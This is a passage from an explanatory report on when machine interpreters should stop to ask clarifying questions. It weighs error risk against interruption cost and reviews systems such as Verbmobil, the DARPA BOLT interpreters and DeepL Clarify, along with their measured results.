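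A check on consequences would instead assess what would happen if a word were wrong. Here, "intoxicated" pointed the doctors towards an overdose and away from other causes, so the machine should have confirmed it even with a score of 0.99. This check works for words that nobody has listed in advance, but it doesn't identify what else a word might mean. If the machine asked the patient "¿Intoxicado?", he would probably say yes, and the mistake would look confirmed.

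The two checks would work better together. The machine could use the possible consequences to decide whether to ask, and the list to find the alternative meanings. It could then ask the patient in Spanish whether he had taken drugs or alcohol, or felt sick to his stomach. A patient in an abnormal mental state might not answer reliably, so the machine should also tell the doctor that the word has a second meaning.

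## When is an interruption worth its cost?

A machine interpreter deciding whether to interrupt has to weigh the likelihood and potential harm of an error against the trouble of asking. Considering the potential harm would have prompted a question about "intoxicado", even though the translation looked certain. The interpreter needn't ask about a doubtful word that doesn't matter to anyone, such as the name of the hotel where a patient's cousin stayed.

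### Programs that can decline to answer

Researchers have studied a simpler version of this decision since the 1950s, in programs that sort inputs into categories. For example, a program that reads handwritten digits can decline to read a smudged one and leave it for a person. Researchers call this a reject option. Selective prediction is the general practice of letting a system decline to answer when it is likely to be wrong.

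*On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) derives the best rule for when a program should decline to answer. The program should decline when the expected penalty for its best answer is greater than the penalty for declining. If the penalty is 100 for a wrong answer and 3 for declining, the program should decline whenever its best answer has more than a 3 percent chance of being wrong.

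In *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010) measure a program that can decline to answer by its coverage, the share of inputs it answers, and its risk, the average loss on those answers. If every error counts the same, the risk is the share of answers that are wrong. Suppose a machine would get 10 doses out of 100 wrong. If it declines the 20 it is least sure of, and 7 of the wrong ones are among them, its coverage is 80 percent. It gets 3 of the remaining 80 wrong, so its risk is 3.75 percent. To avoid those 3 as well, it might have to decline another 40.

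A program can always avoid errors by declining every input. El-Yaniv and Wiener proved that, for one common family of classifiers, some data would force a program that must never err to do this, even though a perfect rule exists. Speech in a clinic is much messier than the data in their proof, so a hospital that insisted on no wrong doses could end up with a machine that rarely interprets doses.

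Chow's rule also needs a number for how bad it is to decline. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) points out that this is hard to set when errors and refusals are measured in different units. In a clinic, errors are measured in harm to a patient and refusals in seconds of delay. A developer can instead fix the highest acceptable risk and maximize coverage, or fix the lowest acceptable coverage and minimize risk. Franc and colleagues proved that all three approaches lead to the same kind of strategy, which is to answer when the expected loss is below some threshold and decline when it is above.

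A hospital could therefore limit the share of sentences that the machine may query, instead of stating how it weighs interruptions against translation errors. The machine should then query the sentences with the greatest expected harm, which are not always the ones it is least sure of. But choosing a limit of 2 percent instead of 4 still implies such a weighting.

### How asking differs from declining

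When a program declines, its part in the case is over. An interpreter that declines leaves a gap in the conversation or hands over to somebody else. If it asks a question, it can still deliver the sentence once it has the answer. But the question may fail, because the doctor may mishear it or the machine may mishear the reply. And if the machine says nothing, the doctor or patient may catch the error anyway. A rule for asking therefore needs five quantities:

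- p is the chance that the rendition is wrong.
- r is the chance that asking fixes a wrong rendition.
- d is the chance that the people in the conversation catch the error unaided.
- L is the harm if they do not catch it.
- c is the cost of interrupting.

If the machine stays silent, the expected harm is p × (1 − d) × L. If it asks, it pays c every time, and some harm remains because the question fails in a share 1 − r of the cases where the rendition was wrong. The total is then c + p × (1 − r) × (1 − d) × L. Asking is better when this total is the smaller of the two, which simplifies to:

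p × r × (1 − d) × L > c

If questions always worked (r = 1) and nobody ever caught an error unaided (d = 0), this would be Chow's rule with a question in place of a refusal.

Designers of AI assistants use the same reasoning, which they call "value of information". A question's value is how much the answer would improve the assistant's decision, on average. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) describes an assistant that subtracts the burden of asking from this value. The assistant completed more tasks with fewer questions than assistants using other methods, including one that chose questions by how much uncertainty they would remove. Asking for the name of the cousin's hotel might remove as much uncertainty as asking for the dose, but only the dose affects what the patient takes.

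Horvitz (1999), in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, had already applied this idea to office software. The LookOut program read a user's email and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule a meeting. If the probability was high, LookOut opened the calendar and filled in an appointment. If it was low, LookOut did nothing, and if it was in between, LookOut asked the user. An unwanted question is less annoying than an unwanted appointment, but a user who does want the appointment would rather not answer a question first. So there are two thresholds, one for asking and one for acting, and both depend on how much the user minds each outcome.

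LookOut also had an option that the rule above leaves out. When it could not determine which day an email referred to, it showed the whole week instead of guessing. An interpreter does something similar by saying "electrical appliances" instead of listing three machines. If more general wording would do little harm, the machine should also weigh it against asking a question.

### The dose and the small talk

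The units for L and c are arbitrary, because only their ratio matters. Suppose an uncaught wrong dose does 100 units of harm, an interruption does 3, and asking fixes 90 percent of wrong renditions. With d = 0, the machine should ask when p is above 3 / (0.9 × 100), or 3.3 percent.

Suppose d = 0.57, the share of misunderstandings that speakers noticed in the InCroMin video calls. The threshold rises to 3 / (0.9 × 0.43 × 100), or about 7.8 percent. The table adds two other kinds of content, with harms chosen for illustration.

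| Content | L | Ask above, if d = 0 | Ask above, if d = 0.57 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dose | 100 | 3.3% | 7.8% |
| Time of an appointment | 20 | 17% | 39% |
| Small talk | 5 | 67% | Never |

Asking about small talk is never worthwhile when d = 0.57. Even if the rendition is certainly wrong, asking would prevent only 0.9 × 0.43 × 5 = 1.9 units of harm, while the interruption itself does 3 units of harm.

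Asking about the doctor's unclear dose is clearly worthwhile. The recogniser gave "fifteen" a probability of 0.55, so p is 0.45, and with d = 0 the question is worth 40.5 units. Even with d = 0.57, it is worth about 17 units.

An average like 0.57 can mislead, though, because d varies with the error. It is close to 1 for an error as odd as the 2,000 diapers. For a wrong but plausible dose, it is close to 0, so the 3.3 percent threshold is safer.

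The rule also assumes that errors cost nothing if somebody catches them, but people have to stop and sort them out. If sorting one out also costs 3 units, the small-talk threshold with d = 0.57 changes from "never" to about 86 percent, which hardly affects how often the machine would ask.

An interruption to check a word can lead a machine interpreter to discard something it heard correctly. *Making grounding decisions* (Skantze, 2007) analysed a spoken system that guided 16 people through a simulated city. The system sometimes checked what it had heard with a single word, such as "Red?" When it had heard correctly, users failed to confirm the word 33 percent of the time, and the system then discarded it. Skantze suggests that users often did not recognise these fragments as questions.

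Better wording can make an interpreter's questions less likely to introduce errors, but some risk will remain. If one question in a hundred turned a correct dose into a wrong one, the threshold with d = 0 would rise from 3.3 to 4.4 percent.

### When the machine underestimates its errors

Suppose the machine reports a 3 percent chance that a dose is wrong, but doses with that score are actually wrong 10 percent of the time. With d = 0, the machine calculates the value of asking as 0.03 × 0.9 × 100 = 2.7 units, which is less than the 3 units lost by interrupting, so it stays silent. The true value is 9 units, so staying silent is worse than asking by an average of 6 units. In 1,000 such doses, 100 would be wrong instead of the expected 30, and asking would have corrected 90 of them.

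The silence is also a mistake if d = 0.57, because 10 percent is above the 7.8 percent threshold.

The same seven-point error would rarely matter for small talk, where the threshold is 67 percent. The threshold is lower when a mistake can do more harm, so for doses, high confidence scores have to be accurate to within a point or two, which is difficult for a speech recogniser in a noisy room. A developer could measure how often doses are wrong at each score, separately for quiet and noisy rooms, and have the machine use those error rates for p instead of the raw score.

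### What an interruption costs

The cost of an interruption includes the time it takes. Skantze measured cost in syllables, because the total number spoken by the user and the system predicted users' satisfaction better than anything else in the data. An interpreter's question adds many syllables, since the machine also has to explain to one person what it is asking the other. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) considers agents that share one human's attention and can keep working while they wait for a reply, but in a consecutive conversation an interpreter's question makes everybody wait.

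An interruption may also make people lose their train of thought. Cutrell, Czerwinski and Horvitz (2001) sent instant messages to people who were searching through a list. The messages were generally disruptive, and people were more likely to forget what they were looking for if a message arrived early in the search. Similarly, a patient who is interrupted just after starting to describe a complicated pain may be more likely to forget what they meant to say.

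Adamczyk and Bailey (2004), in *If Not Now, When?*, tested whether better timing makes an interruption less unpleasant. Sixteen people edited documents, summarised video clips and searched the web while news items filled their screens, each with a question they had to answer at once. Some items appeared between two steps of a task and others during a step. Annoyance was 56 percent higher at the worst moments than at the best, and frustration was 49 percent higher. People also rated the program as 43 percent more respectful of their work when it interrupted at the best moments.

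The timing had no significant effect on how long the tasks took, though the tasks were long enough to hide a small delay. *A Method, System, and Tools for Intelligent Interruption Management* (Adamczyk, Iqbal and Bailey, 2005) reports that in other experiments, interruptions also slowed people down and made them less accurate.

These experiments probably overstate how disruptive a question about a dose would be. The news items had nothing to do with the work, and *Effects of Instant Messaging Interruptions on Computing Tasks* (2000) reports that people took longer to deal with irrelevant messages than relevant ones, and longer to resume their task afterwards. The doctor is already thinking about the dose and only has to repeat a number. But the people in these experiments were working alone. *When Should AI Chime In?* (2026), a paper on AI in group chats, notes that speaking up in a group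 takes several people's attention at once. A question that is only slightly disruptive between one doctor and one patient is therefore more disruptive at a family meeting with six relatives.

Interruptions can also embarrass people, as with the speaker who said "million" instead of "billion". A patient whose accent the machine handles badly may get tired of repeating things and start saying less. A message on the speaker's own screen would avoid some of these problems, if the speaker is looking at it.

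The least visible drawback of interrupting is that unnecessary questions early on make people listen less carefully to useful ones later. When p is only just above 3.3 percent, about 29 of every 30 questions are unnecessary, and after enough of those, a doctor may answer "yes" without listening. If that lowered r from 0.9 to 0.6, the dose threshold would rise to 5 percent.

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Value of Information* that an agent that asks too often can lose its users' trust, but their calculation gives every question the same cost, c, which they acknowledge is a simplification. For an interpreter, c should be higher after several questions that uncovered nothing.

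### Now, at the end of the turn, or later?

In consecutive mode, a machine interpreter rarely gains anything by interrupting while someone is speaking. The listener hasn't heard the translation yet, so nobody can act on a mistake, and the speaker may clear up the doubt in the next few words. *Learning to Interrupt in Language-based Multi-agent Communication* (2026) describes AI agents that interrupted too early. In a guessing game, the listening agent sometimes interrupted as soon as it heard that its previous answer was wrong, and so missed the correction that followed. In a scheduling task, it sometimes interrupted after hearing when a free slot began but before hearing when it ended.

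If a mid-sentence question does 6 units of harm and a question at the end of the turn does 3, the dose threshold with d = 0 is 6.7 percent mid-sentence and 3.3 percent at the end of the turn. The machine should still interrupt mid-sentence if the sound is so bad that it is missing every sentence, because waiting only gives the speaker more to repeat.

While it waits to interrupt, the machine can try a stronger model or look for the answer elsewhere. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* compares searching for missing information with asking a person for it, and assumes that after a failed search, the next one is never more likely to succeed and is often less likely to. The machine should therefore make one or two quick checks and then ask.

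The end of a turn can also be a bad time to ask a question. If a patient falls silent halfway through describing an assault, the machine should not use the pause to check a street name. *When Should AI Chime In?* tests timing against the judgement of people who took part in the conversations, and it accepts more than one moment as right because even they did not always agree.

The end of the turn is usually the best time to ask about a dose, but less urgent questions can wait longer. The email assistant LookOut delayed its offers of help because users wanted time to read each message first, and it waited longer for longer ones. If a user ignored its question, LookOut waited for a time that depended on how likely the user was to want help, then apologised and withdrew. An interpreter could similarly drop an unanswered question about a street name, but it should not drop one about a dose just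 because the doctor was busy typing.

How long a question can wait depends on when somebody will act on the answer. Correcting a dose is useful until the patient takes the medicine, although it is much harder once the patient has left. A correction to a request for consent is useless after the search or operation has begun. If a patient agreed to surgery partly because of a mistranslated risk, the doctor has to ask for consent again after the machine corrects the number.

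In simultaneous mode, the machine can hold back doubtful words for a few seconds, or say its best guess and correct it later. Interrupting with a question would make the listener miss what the speaker says next. Several people in Adamczyk and Bailey's experiment turned down the video's sound while they answered the pop-up question. They could then go back to the clip, which a listener at a live speech cannot do.

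A later correction also requires more than an early question, because the listener must realise that the machine is speaking for itself, work out which earlier statement was wrong and replace it. The machine can make this clear by saying, "The interpreter said fifteen milligrams earlier. The correct dose is fifty." Saying "fifty" in a later sentence may not be enough. When Skantze's system included a misheard word in its next sentence, which gave users a chance to object, they left the mistake uncorrected 82 percent of the time.

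### Why one fixed threshold does not work

A developer could skip all these estimates and pick one confidence score below which the machine reacts. Fantinuoli's illustrative cut-offs, 0.75 for speech recognition and 0.6 for translation quality, are a useful test case, although a score below them doesn't trigger a question.

If the recognition score is a well-calibrated probability, a machine that asks a question when the score falls below 0.75 will ask whenever the chance of error, p, is above 25 percent. For a dose with d = 0, the right threshold is 3.3 percent, so the machine would relay every dose with a chance of error between 3.3 and 25 percent without asking. In small talk, where the right threshold is 67 percent, it would ask far too often.

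Horvitz notes that designers who set a threshold directly are implicitly weighing harms against benefits. A threshold of 25 percent is right only if an uncaught error does about 4.4 times as much harm as an interruption, and very few people would accept that ratio for a prescription.

Checking the two scores separately can also miss renditions that are more likely to be wrong than right. If the recognition score is 0.76 and the quality score is 0.61, neither triggers a reaction. But if both were true probabilities and the two kinds of error were independent, the rendition would have only a 46 percent chance of being right. A quality score is usually not a probability, so a developer would first have to find out how often renditions with a given score are wrong.

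Under Fantinuoli's sample instruction, the model should use simpler language and explain abbreviations when it interprets for a layperson in a clinic, but the two thresholds stay the same.

Dong and colleagues provide some evidence that a threshold suited to one situation fails in another. They had language models ask yes-or-no questions to identify either an animal, for a reward of 1, or a patient's disease, for a reward of 10. In one set of tests with Gemini 2.5 Flash, they tried stopping the questions after various fixed numbers or at various confidence thresholds. When each question carried a penalty of 0.01, the best policy was to keep asking until the model was 90 percent confident. At a penalty of 0.10, the best threshold was 50 percent, and at 0.20 it was best to ask nothing.

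The paper's own method estimated the value of each question and asked it only if that value exceeded the cost. Across all the paper's tasks, the method matched or beat the best fixed policy in 18 of 20 comparisons, without any tuning. But in the Gemini test it did worse than the best fixed policy at the two highest costs. When a question cost 0.20, it still asked some questions and scored −0.96, while a model that asked nothing scored 0. The models' probabilities were also less accurate for diseases than for animals, and because the method multiplies probabilities by costs, errors in the probabilities make its estimates wrong.

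Skantze's results show how much the threshold can vary within one conversation. Mishearing the user's destination added about 262 syllables, mishearing a mailbox mentioned as a landmark added about 76, and getting the number of storeys on a building wrong added about 11. Given these figures, the system should accept a destination without checking only if it is about 96 percent sure. For the mailbox, about 83 percent is enough. It should never ask about the storeys, because accepting or ignoring the word is always expected to add fewer syllables than asking. Skantze did not test these thresholds on new users, and they depend on how people reacted to one system. Syllable counts also can't capture all the consequences of getting a dose wrong.

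Staff can understand a fixed threshold, and an investigator can check afterwards whether the machine followed it. A developer can keep most of these advantages by setting a separate threshold for each type of content.

### Can the machine know how much harm an error would do?

Applying the rule requires a value for L, which a machine cannot know in the middle of a conversation. "Seven o'clock" may be when the patient's bus leaves or when the patient has to take insulin. A relative's name may be part of an anecdote or the name of the only person who can consent for a child. Even a doctor may not know that a detail matters until the test results arrive.

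The machine can estimate L from the type of content. Errors in doses, names of medicines, allergies, negations and requests for consent can do serious harm, and a model can usually recognise these types from the surrounding words. A hospital could give each type a value of L in advance, as in the table above. Skantze's system could do the same with destinations and landmarks, since it distinguished between a user choosing where to go and one describing the surroundings.

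Rough values are enough when the doubt is large. For the blurred dose, with p = 0.45 and d = 0, asking is worthwhile whenever L is above 7.4, so the machine would still be right to ask even if the hospital's figure of 100 were more than ten times too high. The values need to be more precise when p is close to the threshold, but the choice matters less there because asking and staying silent have nearly the same expected cost.

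A list of risky content types, such as doses, names and negations, will leave out some dangerous words. It would not include "intoxicado", which describes how someone feels. The harm also depends on both what the speaker said and what the machine heard, just as the loss in Franc and colleagues' formula depends on both the true answer and the chosen one. In an instruction about medicine, confusing "fifteen" with "fifty" could injure the patient, but confusing "every evening" with "each night" would change nothing.

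The machine has to compare the possible readings because the recogniser can miss a negation. If a doctor says "You can't take these together" and the recogniser outputs "can", a check that looks for negations in the transcript will not find one. The machine would have to detect that "can't" was the second most likely word and that it would reverse the advice. It could then ask the doctor, "Is it safe to take them together, or not safe?"

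## What happened when translation systems asked questions or showed their doubts?

Since the 1990s, engineers have been building machine interpreters that stop to ask speakers what they meant. An early one was Verbmobil, developed in a German government research project to help two people agree on a date for a business meeting. Its designers assumed that both people understood at least some English, so it translated only on demand. *A Robust and Efficient Three-Layered Dialogue Component for a Speech-to-Speech Translation System* (Alexandersson, Maier and Reithinger, 1994) gave Verbmobil the task of starting a clarification dialogue when its processing broke down, but left the details for later.

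By 1997 the system could ask about three kinds of problem, which Maier, Reithinger and Alexandersson (1997), in *Clarification Dialogues as Measure to Increase Robustness in a Spoken Dialogue System*, describe:

- Words that sound alike, such as "Juni" and "Juli" (June and July), or "fünfzehn" and "fünfzig" (fifteen and fifty).
- Words outside the recogniser's vocabulary. Verbmobil guessed that these were names and asked the speaker to confirm it.
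- Impossible dates. If a speaker proposed April 31, Verbmobil asked whether they meant April 30.

Verbmobil asked only yes-or-no questions, because its separate recogniser for "yes" and "no" was almost always right. If the speaker accepted an option, Verbmobil put it into the sentence and continued translating. If the speaker rejected every option or took too long to answer, it asked them to rephrase the whole sentence.

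The designers tried to have the system ask only questions that users could understand. The recogniser sometimes confused "Halle" (hall) with "fahren" (to drive), but a speaker who had said one would not understand why the machine was asking about the other, so the designers left that pair out. When answering a question would have required knowledge of linguistics, the system used a default instead of asking.

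Verbmobil still asked too often when all three kinds of question were switched on. One reason was that it had a list of similar-sounding words and asked about any that appeared in the transcript, however clearly the speaker had said them. A doctor would have had to confirm every "fifteen". Maier and colleagues cite Detlev Krause's simulations, in which a hidden person operated the system, as evidence that interruptions put stress on users and harm both performance and acceptance. To address this, they gave each kind of question a separate switch. They don't report how many errors the questions prevented.

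### Finding the doubtful word

From about 2012 to 2015, two American teams built more selective interpreters for BOLT, a translation programme of the US defence research agency DARPA. Both systems translated between English and Iraqi Arabic. The research institute SRI led one team, which included Columbia University, and the company BBN built the other system.

*Can You Give Me Another Word for Hyperbaric?* (Ayan, Mandal and colleagues, 2013) describes how SRI's system located an error. The recogniser gave later programs its alternatives for each word, with their probabilities, instead of only the most likely transcript. A second program used these probabilities, the speaker's pitch, loudness and speed, and the sentence's grammar to estimate the chance that each word was wrong. The system then replaced the most doubtful stretch with an X and analysed the grammar again to work out what kind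 of word belonged there.

The team preferred missing an error to asking a needless question. Compared with using the recogniser's probabilities alone, the full method could raise the share of alarms that were correct from 60 to 80 percent, while losing 10 percent of recall. It was much worse at working out what was missing. It identified the right part of speech for only 42 percent of the stretches it found, so it could easily ask the wrong question even when it had correctly located an error.

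The question depended on the type of error:

| Problem | What the speaker said | What the system asked for |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown name | "Hello, my name is Captain Hill." | The spelling of the name |
| Unknown word | "We recently got a large philanthropic donation." | Another word or phrase for it |
| Mispronounced word | "We need to collect some demographees about your family." | "Collect some what?" |
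| Two words with one sound | "We need some patients to use this medication." | A choice between "patience" and "patients", with a definition of each |
| Word with no known translation | "We should not have any unforeseen difficulties." | Another word for "unforeseen" |

For the first two, the system played the speaker's own recording of the word. This was a good solution because the system could not recognize the word, and reading out its incorrect transcript would have confused the speaker.

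The program then had to fit the speaker's answer into the original sentence. When a speaker asked where the hyperbaric chamber was, the recogniser produced "hyper bar ick chamber". If the speaker then offered "the high pressure chamber", the program could match "the" and "chamber" in both versions and replace the words between them, giving "where is the high pressure chamber". It checked the new sentence for errors before translating it, then checked the translation for unknown words. Either check could lead to another question.

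BBN's system could handle names without asking speakers to spell them. *Active Error Detection and Resolution for Speech-to-Speech Translation* (Prasad, Kumar and colleagues, 2012) gives the example of a Sergeant Gonzalez, whose name the recogniser turned into "guns all us". The system asked only whether the doubtful sound was a name. If the speaker said yes, it inserted the recording of "Sergeant Gonzalez" into the spoken Arabic sentence.

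BBN's system also tried to resolve uncertainties by itself. If a word had several meanings, the system needed two of four sources to agree on one: the translation program, a list of telltale words nearby, a separate program that predicted the meaning, and the speaker. It asked the speaker only if the other three could not settle the meaning. For "charge" in "I am looking for the man in charge", it might ask the speaker to choose between being in command, a payment and an accusation. The speaker could skip any question by saying "go ahead".

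### How often a question fixed the error

The US standards institute NIST collected 121 English sentences to test SRI's system, each aimed at one likely error. The system missed the error or failed to clear it up in 33 of them. In the other 88 (73 percent), it arrived at English words with the right meaning. It then translated the doubtful part correctly in 54 sentences, partly correctly in 23 and wrongly in 11. Across all 121 sentences, the listener got a fully correct translation of the doubtful part in 45 percent and one that was at least partly correct in 64 percent.

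The 11 failures show that a speaker can clear up what was said without helping the machine translate it into Arabic. Ayan and colleagues do not report how many of the 121 would have been correct without a question, or how long the questions took.

BBN compared the translations before and after its system asked questions. English speakers read out sentences that contained planned errors, and the researchers checked whether the troublesome word or phrase reached the Arabic version. Of 103 attempts, 13 (12.6 percent) succeeded before the questions and 48 (46.6 percent) succeeded after them. Clarification took an average of 1.4 turns.

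| Planned error | Attempts | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown word | 46 | 3 | 20 |
| Word with several meanings | 18 | 4 | 10 |
| Words that sound the same | 15 | 4 | 5 |
| Unknown name | 12 | 1 | 5 |
| Unfinished sentence | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Mispronunciation | 5 | 1 | 2 |
| Idiom | 2 | 0 | 1 |

The questions helped least with words that sound the same, which are the closest thing in this test to "fifteen" and "fifty". That may be chance, since there were only 15 such attempts. The whole test was also narrower than it looks, because the 103 attempts came from 25 different sentences (Kumar, Roy and colleagues, 2013, *Interactive Error Resolution Strategies for Speech-to-Speech Translation Systems*).

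The system's main limitation was detecting errors. It recognised 59 percent of the planned errors as problems that one of its questions could fix, and better-worded questions could not have fixed the rest.

Some of the exchanges counted as successes would not be accurate enough for a court. One speaker said that utility prices were "extortionate", a word missing from the recogniser's vocabulary. When asked to rephrase, the speaker said that the price seemed very high, and the researchers counted the idea as transferred. An open request to rephrase encourages people to choose easier words, which are often weaker. This does little harm in a conversation about electricity bills, but it could weaken a witness's accusation.

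Prasad and colleagues name two limits of their test. Every sentence was designed to produce an error, while many sentences in real conversations contain none. The test also did not compare the machine's questions with the repairs two people would have made on their own.

### A live test with the questions switched on and off

In January 2015, NIST tested BBN's system with nine pairs of people in a study that dealt with both limits. *Error-Tolerant Speech-to-Speech Translation* (Kumar, Hewavitharana and colleagues, 2015) reports the results. One person in each pair spoke English and the other Iraqi Arabic. They sat in separate rooms, saw each other through a glass wall and could talk only through the machine. Each pair had two two-hour sessions, one with the system's questions on and one with them off, in an order that varied between pairs.

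In each session, a pair had up to 16 tasks and under eight minutes for each. Tasks included finding out how much damage a natural disaster had caused, and others were about sports, family or pets. The system now asked both speakers questions, each in their own language. Six judges later rated the conversations from −3 to +3.

| Measure | Questions on | Questions off |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations held | 113 | 125 |
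| Average length in seconds | 396 | 378 |
| Turns by the English speaker | 9.2 | 8.0 |
| Turns by the Iraqi Arabic speaker | 9.7 | 8.5 |
| Goal achieved (−3 to +3) | 2.27 | 2.40 |
| Translation quality (−3 to +3) | 1.79 | 1.89 |

The questions made conversations 5 percent longer, with about 15 percent more turns, and the judges saw no improvement. Yet the judges rated the questions' helpfulness at 1.70 on average, well above neutral. People can evidently find a machine's questions helpful even when they don't improve the conversation, so developers should not rely on such ratings alone.

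One of Kumar and colleagues' results was more encouraging. In difficult tasks, the score for achieving the goal was 2.10 with questions and 2.00 without. In easy tasks, it was 2.47 with questions and 2.73 without. They conclude that questions help only when the system is struggling. This is plausible, but the evidence is weak because chance alone could produce both differences. They called a task difficult if it had scored below average with the questions off. Some of those tasks had probably scored badly by chance and would have gone better the second time with or without questions. For the same reason, some of the "easy" tasks would have gone worse.

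Asking questions might still help a machine interpreter in a clinic. The system asked 420 questions in 113 conversations, or 3.7 per conversation, and the conversations were 18 seconds longer, so each question added only about five seconds overall. The possible benefit was also small, because the pairs were already achieving their goals without help and few tasks involved a detail that could hurt anyone. By the reasoning of the previous section, a machine should hardly ever ask about pets. A five-second question about a doubtful dose could be more worthwhile, but the test did not measure that.

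The average also hides large differences between people. The number of turns varied more than twice as much between pairs of speakers as between topics. A clinic could find that most patients barely notice the questions while a few hear them constantly.

Kumar and colleagues suggest letting users switch the questions on when they need them, but note that users would have to know when the system was having trouble. The speakers in the Czech video calls often did not notice that anything was wrong.

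### Errors that no question caught

SRI's system was also used in live conversations with native speakers of Iraqi Arabic, some of whom complained afterwards about the translations. In *Morphological Modeling for Machine Translation of English-Iraqi Arabic Spoken Dialogs*, Kirchhoff, Tam and colleagues (2015) analysed the records of 30 interactions and found that Arabic verbs in the wrong grammatical person were a frequent cause. One English speaker asked for people to leave "so we can secure the area to make sure no one gets hurt". The Arabic translation made the listeners responsible for making sure no one got hurt.

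The system had a program for asking questions and another for finding translation errors, but neither flagged these verbs. The recogniser had transcribed the words correctly, and the translation program had all of them in its vocabulary. The problem was that an Arabic verb has to show who is making sure, which the English doesn't specify.

The team dealt with this by improving the translation instead of asking more questions. They had a program work out the subject of each English verb and attach it to the verb before translation. In a sample of 143 verbs, the share with the right person and number rose from 37 to 67 percent. The extra step took a few thousandths of a second per sentence and required no interruptions. But about half of the remaining errors depended on earlier conversation or on the situation, as when a speaker says "The first step is to make sure" without saying who should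 do it. Some of those would be worth asking about, if a machine can detect them.

### What false alarms do

For the live test, BBN set its detector to raise few false alarms. In advance tests it had raised them on 1 percent of English words and 2 percent of Iraqi Arabic words. In the live test it caught 30 percent of the misheard English words and 24 percent of the Arabic ones. Because the recogniser misheard only about 6 or 7 words in 100, false alarms could still make up a large share of the total. If the false-alarm rates stayed the same as in the advance tests, every 100 English words produced about 1.7 correct alarms and 0.9 false ones, so roughly a third of the alarms were false. In Arabic, about half were false.

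In one false alarm, the system read the English speaker's whole sentence back, warned that it might not be able to translate "yeah", and asked whether that was a name. The speaker said "go ahead", and the system translated the sentence. The exchange was harmless, and a patient person would tolerate it a few times.

A false alarm can do more damage if the speaker tries to answer it. Liu, Sloan and colleagues (2014) studied this in a laboratory at Columbia, in *Detecting Inappropriate Clarification Requests in Spoken Dialogue Systems*. Seventeen Americans read sentences aloud from a screen, and a simulated system replied with prepared questions modelled on those of SRI's interpreter. Some questions fitted the sentence, while others contained mistakes the real system had made, such as asking for another word for "Afdhal", which is a name, or offering two meanings of a word when the speaker meant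 neither.

Some people corrected the system. When it asked one speaker to spell the "name" in a sentence about the need to "dole out punishment", the speaker replied that it was a phrase, not a name. An interpreter that merged this reply into the original sentence could have passed that remark on to the listener. Other people ignored the mistake. When the system asked for another word for "perbaric", one speaker just said "Hyperbaric chamber", which was the most useful reply.

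The researchers then trained a program to tell from the reply whether the question had been a mistake. It was right 88.5 percent of the time. Always guessing "mistake" would have been right 63 percent of the time, because the researchers had deliberately made most of the questions bad. The program had most trouble with people who calmly supplied the missing word, since their replies to good and bad questions looked alike. It used only written transcripts, which left out any irritated tone that might have helped identify some of the bad questions.

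A machine interpreter could use such a check to withdraw a bad question and go back to the original sentence. A current language model might do this without special training, but Columbia's experiment didn't involve translation or a second person waiting for the result.

### Open or specific questions

Columbia researchers also studied when people would ask a question themselves. In *Modelling Human Clarification Strategies*, Stoyanchev, Liu and Hirschberg (2013) took 925 sentences from conversations held through an earlier SRI interpreter and replaced the words it had misrecognized with "XXX". Three online workers read each sentence and decided whether they would stop the speaker or carry on.

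They would have asked a question 38 percent of the time when one word was missing and 48 percent of the time when several were. They were more likely to ask about a noun or an adjective than about a small grammatical word. They often did not ask about missing verbs, which they were also good at guessing.

All three workers made the same choice for only 39 percent of the sentences. If each had chosen at random, with the same overall preference for carrying on, they would have agreed on about 27 percent. So they had some shared sense of when to ask, but not much. Their job was also easier than an interpreter's, because a reader can leave a gap in a sentence and move on, while an interpreter has to say something in its place.

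Most of the questions they wrote were specific, partly because the instructions asked for specific ones where possible. In *Towards Natural Clarification Questions in Dialogue Systems*, Stoyanchev, Liu and Hirschberg turned these questions into rules that a computer could use to write its own. The simplest rule repeats the sentence up to the missing word and adds "what", as in "The doctor will most likely prescribe what?" Another rule produces a short question with "which", such as "Which plans?" in response to "Do you have anything other than these XXX plans?"

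People then rated 84 computer-written questions and 84 human-written ones from 1 to 5, including on whether they would rather hear the question than a request to repeat the whole sentence. On that item, the computer's questions scored 3.37 and the human ones 3.32, both slightly in favor of the specific question. The "which" questions did best, at 4.00. Questions produced by a rule for errors near the start of a sentence did worst, at 2.13, and included clumsy ones such as "What about arrives tomorrow?"

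People mildly preferred a specific question, and strongly preferred a good question to a bad one. But they only rated the questions on a screen and never had to answer them, so the ratings do not show whether specific questions get better answers. BBN's live test does not show this either, because it compared asking with not asking and did not vary the wording. To ask a good specific question, the system also has to hear the rest of the sentence correctly. In one of the mistaken questions from the Columbia laboratory, the system asked, "Supplies of I see them what?", when a plain request to repeat would have been better.

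The test also did not compare voice with a screen. BBN had built a version with a touch screen and visual cues, but the pairs in NIST's test used the spoken version, which was meant for people who needed to look at something else.

### Clarify, and what silence comes to mean

Language models have since made it much easier to write sensible questions. DeepL sells a feature called Clarify that asks users of its written translator about ambiguous passages. DeepL's *How we made Clarify* lists what the feature can ask about, including words with several meanings, idioms, abbreviations, levels of formality and the order of day and month in a date. If an English text mentions a doctor, the German translation usually has to specify a man or a woman, and Clarify can ask which is right.

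Like Verbmobil's designers, DeepL's did not want to overwhelm people with questions, so they grouped related ones to avoid asking repeatedly whether the same lawyer is male or female. They also used reactions to early versions to find questions the system should not have asked and questions it should have asked but didn't.

DeepL's first versions took 20 seconds to produce their questions. The company later cut this to about two seconds, which is fast enough for editing text. In a conversation, that delay is added to the time needed to recognize speech, read the question aloud and get an answer, and listeners may mistake a pause that long for a stumble. DeepL's documentation for its live voice service describes no similar questions.

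DeepL gives no figures for how many mistranslations Clarify prevents, but it reports that customers say the feature gives them confidence, particularly when they have nobody to check a translation. Simon Lenz, an engineer on the project, says that because the questions are visible, he "can be confident that there are no ambiguities".

That confidence is justified only if the system finds nearly all of the ambiguities. Once a machine sometimes asks questions, users will take its silence to mean that everything else is fine. In BBN's live test, the recogniser misheard 5.7 percent of English words overall and, by the same rough arithmetic as before, about 4.1 percent of the words the system didn't flag. For a doctor who relied on the machine's silence, the error rate would have been less than two percentage points below the overall rate.

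A current system would do better on both counts, but if it asks about some doses, it may still make people less careful about the ones it passes over. One way to limit this risk is to promise only what the machine can deliver. It could tell the doctor at the start that it will read back every dose but does not check everything else.

### Marks and back-translations

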